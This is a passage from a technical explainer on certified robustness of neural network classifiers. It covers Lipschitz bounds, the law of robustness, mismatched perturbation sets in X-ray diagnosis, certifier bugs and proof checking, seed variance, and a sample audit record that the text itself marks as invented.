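Some inputs also change in jumps. Suppose a hospital's risk score records smoking as 0 for no and 1 for yes. A certificate for changes of up to 0.05 doesn't cover a clerk ticking the wrong box, which changes the entry by 1. The changes it does cover produce values, such as 0.05, that no record can contain. A verifier has to check both values separately, as Tumlin and colleagues did for sex in census data. Numeric codes can also place unrelated categories close together. If ward 3 is intensive care and ward 4 is dermatology, a network that reads the code as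 a number treats the two as almost the same.

The smoothness assumption can also fail when software encodes missing values as ordinary numbers. Suppose it divides blood pressure by 200 and records a missing measurement as 0. A patient with a pressure of 40, which becomes 0.2, is in danger of dying, while a patient with no measurement is probably fairly well. A risk score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can differ by at most 0.2 between them, so it must understate the first patient's risk or overstate the second's. A separate field set to 1 for missing values and 0 otherwise would solve this, because the two patients' inputs would then be at least 1 apart.

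Preparing an image for the network can greatly magnify a small change. Many programs stretch the contrast so that the darkest pixel becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1. Suppose almost every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray has brightness 0.4, the darkest has 0 and the brightest has 0.5. Stretching doubles every value, so most pixels reach the network at 0.8. If a fault raises one pixel from 0.4 to 1, the image already spans the full range, so the program leaves the other pixels at 0.4. The raw image has changed by 0.6 in ℓ2, but the network's input has changed by about 0.4 × 224 = 90. Hard thresholds can have a similar effect. If a program crops the picture wherever brightness exceeds 0.5, a change of one grey level can alter the crop. A certificate for the network's input therefore covers the raw image only if the proof also accounts for the preparation steps.

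### The law of robustness

Wrong labels in the training data also make networks steep. If a network learns a wrong label for an X-ray, its score has to change quickly between that X-ray and similar ones with correct labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

The law of robustness, a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, states how steep such a network must be. Let n be the number of training cases, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. Labels lie between −1 and 1, and σ² is the noise level, the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make. If the network's squared error on the training cases is lower than σ² by ε, then with high probability

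Lipschitz constant ≥ c × ε × √(nd/p),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Distances are on a scale where a typical input has a length of about 1.

The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L that is fixed before anyone collects the data is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so its chance of fitting n noisy labels is roughly e^(−ε²nd/L²), apart from constants. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a real chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about ε²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which is that L must be at least about ε√(nd/p).

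For 10,000 greyscale X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, nd is about 500 million. The factor √(nd/p) is 224 for a network with 10,000 parameters, one per image. It falls to about 8 with eight million parameters and to 1 with 500 million. These figures omit the constant c, so they show only how the requirement scales. A large network can still be as steep as a small one, because the law makes size necessary for smoothness but not sufficient.

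The law has three conditions:

- **Noisy labels.** Without noise, a smooth function might fit any number of cases. The law also doesn't apply to a network whose training error stays above the noise level because it ignores the wrong labels.
- **Limited parameters.** The parameters can't be extremely large, and a small change to them can't change the function too much. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.
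- **Isoperimetry.** Every function with a small Lipschitz constant must be nearly constant over almost all inputs. This holds for Gaussian noise and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but real images may not satisfy it.

Wu and colleagues removed the third condition and proved a weaker limit, of order √(n/p) without the factor d, for any data within a bounded region. This could explain why far smaller networks sometimes suffice. They note that a network with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, for which nd is 154 million.

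A network of any size that fits its training data has a proven lower limit, of order n^(1/d), on how steeply its output must change, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For X-rays, d is so large that n^(1/d) is practically 1. For a million patient records with five measurements each, it is about 16. With so few dimensions, patients with different labels lie close together, so the function must change steeply between them, however many parameters the network has.

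Shmalo removed the limit on the weights for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With m neurons, such a network must have a Lipschitz constant L of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs counted the possible weight settings, which is impossible when weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo instead counts the resulting functions, which works because the slope can change by at most 2L at each kink. For inputs that are well separated in many dimensions, Shmalo also describes a network with 2n neurons that fits all the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

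A classifier's final output is a label, which has no Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, this distance is at most of order 1/√d, or 1/224 for the X-rays, if a classifier has about as many parameters as training cases and fits the labels better than the true pattern allows. A large average distance requires about nd parameters. The theorem also applies to networks that round their values. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger distances and higher test accuracy. Even when the average distance is large, some patients may be very close to the boundary.

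### Fitting noise and robustness on new cases

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, which is whether a low loss under attack on training cases carries over to new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives part of an answer for the squared loss. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, and the network has a training error of 0.04 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 can then change the output by at most 0.1. The root mean square error on the training cases is √0.04 = 0.2, so their average loss under attack is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. No predictor can have an average loss below 0.25 on new cases, even without an attack. The loss under attack is therefore at least 0.16 higher on new cases than on training cases.

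A smaller Lipschitz constant makes this guaranteed gap larger, because the network then reproduces the noisy labels even under attack. A developer who sees only training figures could easily mistake such a network for a robust one.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the whole class of functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with a low loss under attack, the bound depends on the attack's radius, which they present as a change in the law. But a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the attack. Their bound for radius zero applies to the same network and is at least as high as the bounds for other radii, so the dependence on the radius comes from the proof. The paper has no experiments.

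### A ball that is too small and too large at once

Perfectly smooth scores would not make the norm ball a good description of real disturbances. As noted earlier, an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each value by only about two thirds of one grey level out of 255. The table shows other changes to such an image, calculated for illustration, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

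| Change | ℓ2 size | Largest change to one value, in grey levels | Should "no finding" stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stuck pixel, 0.5 too bright | 0.87 | 128 | yes |
| Faint lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, 0.05 brighter than its surroundings | 0.87 | 13 | no |
| Whole image brighter by ten levels | 15.2 | 10 | yes |
| Thin haze that mixes 10% white into a mid-grey image | 19.4 | 13 | yes |

An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 includes the lesion but is far too small to include the brightening, which no radiologist would mind. If the picture shows 36 cm of the chest, the lesion is 16 mm across. If a classifier outputs "no finding" for a healthy X-ray with a certified radius of 1, the certificate proves that it would still output "no finding" if the lesion appeared. The same problem could arise with a distant pedestrian of the same size and contrast in a car's camera picture.

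Changing the radius or the norm doesn't solve this. The stuck pixel and the lesion have the same ℓ2 size, so every ℓ2 ball that includes the harmless fault also includes the lesion. Under ℓ∞, the lesion and the haze are the same size. The problem is less severe at small radii. At 36/255, the smaller of the two radii for which LipNeXt has ImageNet results, the ball includes a lesion of this contrast only if it is no more than one pixel wide.

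Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe the conflict in general terms in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A distance is misaligned with human judgement if some image with a different true label is closer to the original than some image with the same label. If the certified radius stops short of the differently labelled image, the classifier may still fail on the image with the same label, which is farther away. If the radius includes the differently labelled image, the classifier has to mislabel it. They prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would make it possible to classify each image by its nearest labelled example. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple by a change of ℓ2 size 19, about the size of the haze in the table.

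### How often the true label changes

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether changes within an ℓ∞ radius could make people see a different digit in images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images. At a radius of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

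A network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at that radius matched the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, but matched people's new label on only 63%. It matched people's label on 12% of the handmade examples. Among the automatic examples that people now read as a different digit, an ordinarily trained network matched their label on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks built to resist attacks. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that training for robustness can make this kind of error more common.

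A radius of 0.4 lets an attacker change every pixel by 102 grey levels, far more than anyone can certify on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. By their criteria, the original object was no longer recognizable in 727 of these. For 39% of those, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

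About 280 of the 10,000 test images, or 3%, had therefore turned into pictures of something else. If a network had a certificate at 8/255 for the original label of such an image, the certificate would guarantee that the network mislabels the altered version. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges, all from the research team. An attack designed to change what people see, instead of what the network computes, might succeed on more images.

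Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate a much tighter limit in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They model each class as a probability distribution over images, spread every image over the ball around it, and calculate how much the classes then overlap. No classifier can be both correct and robust where the classes overlap. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they conclude that certified robust accuracy can't exceed 67.49%. The network described earlier, which was trained for verification, has already reached 66.04%.

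Zhang and Sun's limit is probably too low. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood strong attacks on 73.71% of images at four times that radius. Both figures could be right only if the attacks missed many failures. Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distributions from a limited number of images, and such estimates are unreliable in 3,072 dimensions.

Researchers disagree about whether classes overlap at these radii. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites evidence that the usual radii are much smaller than the distances between classes in real datasets. Zhang and Sun reply that people have given differing labels to more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10. Both can be true because a dataset contains only a few of the images that could exist. A photograph of a cat can be far from every photograph of a dog in the dataset and still be close to an ambiguous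 image that the dataset doesn't include. Tramèr and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how a network can ignore real changes to a digit and still do well on the test set. All the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so the altered digits would rarely appear there.

### False alarms from a verifier

Verifiers can also make the opposite error, a false alarm. They report a counterexample whenever the label changes inside the ball, even if the picture now looks like the new class. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, counted such false alarms from α,β-CROWN. They modelled expert judgement with a panel of other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. A counterexample was a false alarm if the tested network's answer was among the accepted labels.

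Their tables list 190 false alarms among 3,320 counterexamples on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). The rates they state, 6.9% and 1.95%, each match a single network. They also checked the results for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network by eye. On MNIST, 79 of 695 counterexamples were false alarms, and the panel had recognized only 35 of them. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 were false alarms, and the panel had recognized eight.

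Afzal and colleagues then changed the property so that the verifier looked only for labels the panel did not accept for the original image. For the MNIST network they had checked by eye, false alarms fell to 3.2% of counterexamples. However, the panel's mistakes become gaps in the proof. If 30% of a medical panel wrongly accepts "normal" for an X-ray with pneumonia, the verifier will no longer report a change from "pneumonia" to "normal".

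### Fog, stickers and faulty sensors

Many disturbances in hospitals and on roads are far outside the certified balls. A classifier may still handle them well, but its certificate is no evidence that it will. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a 10 by 10 pixel sticker that turns black into white has an ℓ2 size of 17. A dead column of pixels in a mid-grey image has an ℓ2 size of 13. Both change individual pixel values by at least half the brightness range, so no useful ℓ∞ ball includes them. The difference in exposure from a new scanner can be enough on its own to exceed the certified radii. Motion blur cut the accuracy of the tissue classifier described earlier by more than half.

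Larger balls would be useless even if developers could certify them. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include an image with the sticker also includes an image with 400 of the faint lesions from the table, which would cover 80% of the picture. A classifier certified on that ball would have to give the image with the lesions the same label as the original.

People can easily recognize many images outside the usual perturbation balls. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) describes attacks that use an image generator to alter pictures. The altered pictures had an average ℓ2 distance of 0.68 from the originals, beyond the usual limit of 0.5, but people still classified 94% of them correctly.

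Robustness to changes within one norm ball also transfers poorly to another. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports that a network trained with TRADES for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 is easy to fool with ℓ2 changes of size √d × 8/255, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius is 1.74. The ℓ2 ball contains every ℓ∞ change the network was trained for, but also changes that concentrate the whole 1.74 on a few pixels.

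### Perturbation sets made for the task

Developers can avoid part of this problem by modelling the disturbance itself. The haze in the table replaces each brightness x with (1 − t)x + t, where t is the share of white. A verifier can check every t from 0 to 0.3, as it checks a range of angles for a rotated sign. The perturbation set then includes heavy haze but no added lesions, so the certificate doesn't require the classifier to ignore lesions.

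A certificate for fog simulated by a formula covers only what the formula describes. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and it may come with glare or a wet lens. Each additional effect needs its own parameter, which multiplies the number of cases to check. Someone also has to show that the formula resembles real fog.

A hospital could also require a verifier to prove that the classifier's output changes from "no finding" whenever a lesion within a stated range of positions, sizes and contrasts appears in the image. This would test directly for missed lesions, which a norm-ball guarantee can count as stability, but only for lesions similar to those modelled.

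Developers can add harmless changes to the images during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly and then changed within an ℓ∞ ball. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but when the ball was large, they still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) notes that no method then available reduced such errors while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks.

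Probabilistic robustness is a looser requirement. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites work that tolerates failures on 1% to 50% of the neighbourhood. Images with a lesion in a particular place make up a tiny share of the neighbourhood, so a classifier can change its answer for them and still meet the requirement. But this guarantee protects little against attacks, as the medical studies showed.

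### Radii that depend on the class

The certified radius could also depend on the diagnosis. For "no finding", the smallest lesion that matters would set the limit. If that lesion is 5 by 5 pixels with a contrast of 0.05, its ℓ2 size is 0.43, and the hospital would report only certified radii below 0.43. To turn an X-ray that shows pneumonia into a healthy one, an attacker has to remove the white patch in the lung. For a patch of 60 by 60 pixels with a contrast of 0.2, that takes an ℓ2 change of 21, so any radius that a program can certify today would be safe to report.

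With the limit set at 0.43, no certificate requires the classifier to miss a lesion that matters. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger tampering with a healthy X-ray, even if the classifier would still have classified the image correctly. Radiologists would also have to agree on the smallest relevant lesion for every disease, and a faint sign in an unusual place could be smaller than the agreed size.

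Several training methods already give each image its own radius, but for a different purpose. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes one that looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. Against AutoAttack, that method did no better than ordinary adversarial training. The paper's own methods set the radii by formula and give much larger radii to images on which the network is already robust.

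None of these methods produces certificates, and all of them set the radius according to the network's behaviour rather than what the image shows. This could make the lesion problem worse. A network that already ignores faint lesions looks robust on healthy X-rays, so it would receive larger radii there and learn to ignore larger lesions.

### When the real disturbance exceeds the assumed one

A bound on the extra loss can still give some protection outside the assumed set. A developer may have measured the worst loss in a ball of radius ε when the real disturbance can reach R. Every image in the larger ball is within R − ε of some image in the smaller one, so the worst loss rises by at most L(R − ε). With L = 1 and ε = 1, this bound is 14.2 for the ten-level brightening, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. The Wasserstein bounds for new hospitals have the same weakness.

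Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derive a bound that doesn't depend on the distance between images. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a final classifier, which computes the scores from that list. Let S be the assumed perturbation set and T the real one, which contains S. The variation V is the largest distance between the features of any two images in T, averaged over all cases. Then

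average worst loss over T − average worst loss over S ≤ s × K × V,

where s is the steepest slope of the loss and K is the Lipschitz constant of the final classifier. The proof is short. For each case, the worst image in S also belongs to T, so its features can't be farther from those of the worst image in T than the variation allows. The final classifier magnifies this difference by at most K, and the loss by at most s.

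Suppose s is 1, K is 2 and fog changes the features by at most 0.15 on average. If the average worst loss over the assumed set is 0.40, it is at most 0.70 in fog. Even a very large change to the pixels does not raise this bound if the feature extractor removes it.

V is hard to find. A search over foggy images can miss the largest variation and so give a value that is too low. Proving a value requires a verifier and a mathematical description of fog, and anyone who has both could usually certify the classifier against fog directly. If nobody knows what the real disturbance will be, V can't be computed at all.

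For that case, Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function, which limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S, for example to at most three times as much. Developers can then reduce the bound by training the network to have little variation over S. Adding a penalty on this variation to the training loss improved accuracy under several kinds of attack that were not used in training.

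Nobody can check the expansion function for an unspecified disturbance. The function doesn't exist for a network whose features are constant inside the assumed ball and change abruptly just outside it. Ordinary adversarial training does little to encourage stability beyond the ball. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a digit classifier trained for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

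## Can an independent auditor check a robustness certificate?

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an X-ray classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 78.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and the hospital asks an outside auditor to check the figure. The auditor could check ordinary accuracy by running the classifier on new X-rays with known diagnoses, but a certificate covers every image within that radius of a given X-ray, which is too many to run. The auditor therefore has to check how the vendor arrived at the figure.

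### The property and the network

The vendor has to state the property in full, because a radius of 0.5 means little without the norm and the brightness scale. Many programs standardize an image before passing it to the network, by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 measured after this step is 0.125 on the original scale.

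The certified network also has to be the one the hospital runs, with the same weights and steps for preparing the image. The auditor can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. If anything in a file changes, its hash almost certainly changes too.

The program that computes the certificates must also be sound, and another person who runs it on the same files must get the same result. Researchers have found failures of both conditions.

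### Rounding and unfinished estimates

The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, while most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994, so a proof that relies on the function never falling doesn't hold for the program.

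The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not specify the order, so two machines can compute different scores from the same file. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when the proven margin is close to zero or when someone has designed a network to exploit them.

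Stopping a calculation too early can cause a larger error. A certifier for Lipschitz networks needs each matrix's largest stretching factor, which many programs estimate by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Then they measure how much the matrix stretches the resulting vector.

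Tobler and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, if a matrix doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, the true factor is 2. An estimate that starts from (1, 1) is 1.58 at first and 1.96 after one round. In a network with ten such layers, that remaining 2% error per layer makes the product 20% too low and every certified radius 25% too large. If the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 however many rounds are run.

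### A fragile network certified as robust

Tobler and colleagues examined the published software for GloRo, the training method described earlier that adds a "not certified" class. They took an MNIST digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training, then repeatedly halved all the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network remained as easy to fool as before.

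The software nevertheless gave it a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the software had certified all 8,682. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. During power iteration, the program divides the vector by its length after each round, and the developers had added 10⁻⁹ to that length. When the weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks from round to round and the estimated Lipschitz constant comes out too low.

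A dishonest vendor could publish a fragile network with such weights and advertise it as robust. A buyer who ran the same faulty software would get the same false figure, so reproducing the result would not reveal the problem.

The software had two more faults. To find the strongest rival of the predicted class, it removed the top score from the list, along with every score tied with it. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the software certified the image at any radius even though the image lay exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such images for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Rounding caused the other fault. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the software computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it certified every image at every radius.

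### A certifier with its own proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. They used the definition of robustness as the specification.

For each network, the program first computes an upper bound on how fast the difference between the scores of every pair of classes can change. Then, for each image, it checks that the top score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair. This check takes about eight milliseconds per image.

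The program computes the bounds with Gram iteration, which approaches the stretching factor from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the example matrix, this gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius too small, which is safe. The program computes with exact fractions, but cuts them off after 16 decimal places to keep them manageable. It then increases the bound by the largest error this could cause.

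| Images | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

On the same networks, certified accuracy is at most 0.22 percentage points higher with the unverified software, so ensuring soundness barely reduces it. The restriction to simple networks reduces it much more. The Dafny program handles only fully connected ReLU layers without constant terms, while the best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at this radius is 78.1%.

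An auditor would still have to trust Dafny and a few standard theorems that the proof assumes. The proof also doesn't fully match the running classifier, because it describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the certifier receives scores from a network that rounds. Tobler and colleagues leave fixing this mismatch to future work.

### When verifiers get it wrong

Verifiers have bugs as well, and the annual competition gives some idea of how often. Its organizers usually don't know the right answers, so they count a proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof that no entrant contradicts goes unnoticed.

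In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools under two rules. The strict rule required a counterexample to break the property exactly, and three of the seven tools had a total of 62 wrong results. The looser rule allowed a miss of up to one millionth. It accepted more counterexamples and so contradicted more proofs, which raised the total to 495 wrong results across five tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no wrong results under either rule.

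Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can also make a proof and a counterexample both look correct, because a property can be true as written but false once the limits are loosened. In 2026 the organizers ran every counterexample in one fixed software version and required its input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the output then missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof.

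Under these rules, α,β-CROWN had one wrong result, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a new and unfinished tool, had 955. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it. One set of 100 problems has known answers because its designer built the networks from logic puzzles that were already solved. An auditor can run any verifier on such a set before trusting its other results.

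Checking the code that runs the network would cover rounding too, but the tools for this are much weaker. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. This error rate doesn't apply to α,β-CROWN or the other specialized tools from the competition. Manino and colleagues also translated some competition problems into C. In 2 of the 208 that had counterexamples, none of the recorded counterexamples still broke the property after translation.

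### Proofs that a small program can check

An auditor doesn't have to trust a verifier that outputs checkable evidence for its results. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Marabou, one of the verifiers in the medical study above, can also produce a proof that no counterexample exists, which a separate, much simpler program checks.

The small network from the section on computing certificates, with its two neurons h₁ and h₂, shows how this works. The verifier split the problem into three cases, and the proof is a tree with one branch for each. In the case where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both zero or positive, the network reduces to three equations:

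margin + h₁ + h₂ = 2.5

h₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0

h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

For this branch, the proof consists of the multipliers 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives margin + 2x₁ = 2.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, a margin of zero or less would make the left side at most 2, which contradicts the equation. The verifier may need a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

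The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case and that the problem at the root of the tree is the one the auditor asked about. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced the method, notes that a flawed proof doesn't mean the property is false. The user gets a warning and can try to prove the failed branch with another tool.

These proofs can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reduced them by removing intermediate results that the final argument doesn't use. The table gives averages per problem, with a proof step being one list of multipliers:

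| Problems | Proof | Steps | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | full | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s |
| | reduced | 53,145 | 288 s | 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | full | 49,202 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s |
| | reduced | 11,550 | 1,406 s | 365 s |

Memory was the main obstacle. With full proofs, 57 of 180 collision-avoidance problems exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit. The simplest form of reduction eliminated these failures and raised the number of solved problems from 123 to 151, although the other 29 then reached the five-hour time limit. An auditor can't yet get such a proof for a modern image classifier. The digit network has only 1,750 neurons, and Isac and colleagues included every competition problem set that the proof-producing version could reasonably handle.

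The proof checker also needs to be verified. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program whose arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language that also lets users prove facts about their programs. They proved that the checker's core, the multiplier argument, is sound. They have not yet proved the rest of the program sound, including the check that the branches cover every case. The new checker is also slower than Marabou's.

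*TorchLean* (2026) rebuilds the verifier's methods inside Lean, a proof-checking language. It proves that interval bounds are sound, but work on the full search that α,β-CROWN uses is still in progress. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Ten networks from one recipe

Even a sound and reproducible certificate applies only to one trained network. Training depends on a random seed, a number that determines choices such as the starting weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with up to five minutes per image.

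The networks had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, an average of 54.3% of images had a robustness proof, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. A vendor who retrains a network with a different seed therefore can't reuse the old percentage of proven images, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

The spread looks less extreme when measured in radii. The average share with a proof falls from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each step of 0.001. Networks whose typical radii differ by 0.001, or one seventh, can therefore differ by 30 points at a radius between those two. An auditor who sees results at several radii can tell such a small shift in radius from a real collapse.

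Le and Cao compare the spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing without a measure of uncertainty. They are right to ask for one, but their ten networks had ordinary training, while most of the 11 papers use networks trained specifically to be certifiable. That training may reduce the differences between seeds, and only repeating it with many seeds could settle the question. Some proofs may also be missing because the verifier ran out of time, not because the network is fragile.

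They repeated the experiment with pictures of frost on Mars, where the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the radius. They also tested whether networks that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. With only 50 images in each half, chance alone can move a share of 60% by about seven points, which is as large as most of the differences between the Mars networks, so the low correlation is weak evidence that robustness fails to carry over from one set of images to another.

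Le and Cao also warn against training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. Each certificate of the chosen network is still valid, but the vendor has to remeasure the share of certified images on new images, as with any reused test set.

### Do certificates mislead their users?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They fear that users who overlook the limits described in the first section will neglect other protections.

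Certificates can help attackers. Anyone who sees that an image has a certified radius of 0.4 knows that smaller changes won't fool the classifier and can start searching farther out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see the radii. They also warn about attackers who measure changes by another norm, the gap described in the previous section.

They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that false confidence could cancel out the benefit. A better reply uses certified robust accuracy, which counts only certified predictions that are correct. Suppose this figure is 60% at radius 0.5 on a set of unaltered X-rays. An attacker who can change each X-ray by up to 0.5 cannot push accuracy on that set below 60%, whichever images they alter and whatever method they use. This security guarantee holds even if the hospital doesn't know which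 images someone has altered, and the argument about single images does not undermine it.

This reply holds only if the attacker stays within the radius, and only on average over many patients. A doctor looking at one X-ray still can't tell a certified mistake from a certified correct answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions are stable against attackers who stay within the radius. Their objection is strongest when a certificate is shown beside each diagnosis as if it were a mark of reliability.

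Hiding the radii gives little protection if the attacker has the network, since an attacker can compute them with one pass through a Lipschitz network. The certifying software shouldn't be secret. Cullen and colleagues themselves want open code that outsiders can audit, following the example of OpenDP, a shared library for privacy software whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it.

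### A sample audit record

The vendor in the opening example might give the auditor the following record. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The label stays the same under every change of ℓ2 size up to 0.5 |
| Input | 224 by 224 greyscale image, brightness from 0 to 1, after cropping and contrast adjustment |
| Network | 32-bit weights, with hashes of the weight file and the preparation code |
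| Method | Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.5, 10,000 votes per image |
| Confidence | At most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image |
| Test cases | 2,000 patients from two hospitals, one X-ray each, unused in training or in choosing the network |
| Software | Version numbers of the certifier and all libraries, and the processor model |

The results come separately for sick and healthy patients:

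| Outcome | Pneumonia | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified at 0.5 | 408 (68%) | 1,162 (83%) |
| Correct, not certified at 0.5 | 120 (20%) | 168 (12%) |
| Wrong | 54 (9%) | 42 (3%) |
| Abstained | 18 (3%) | 28 (2%) |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 |

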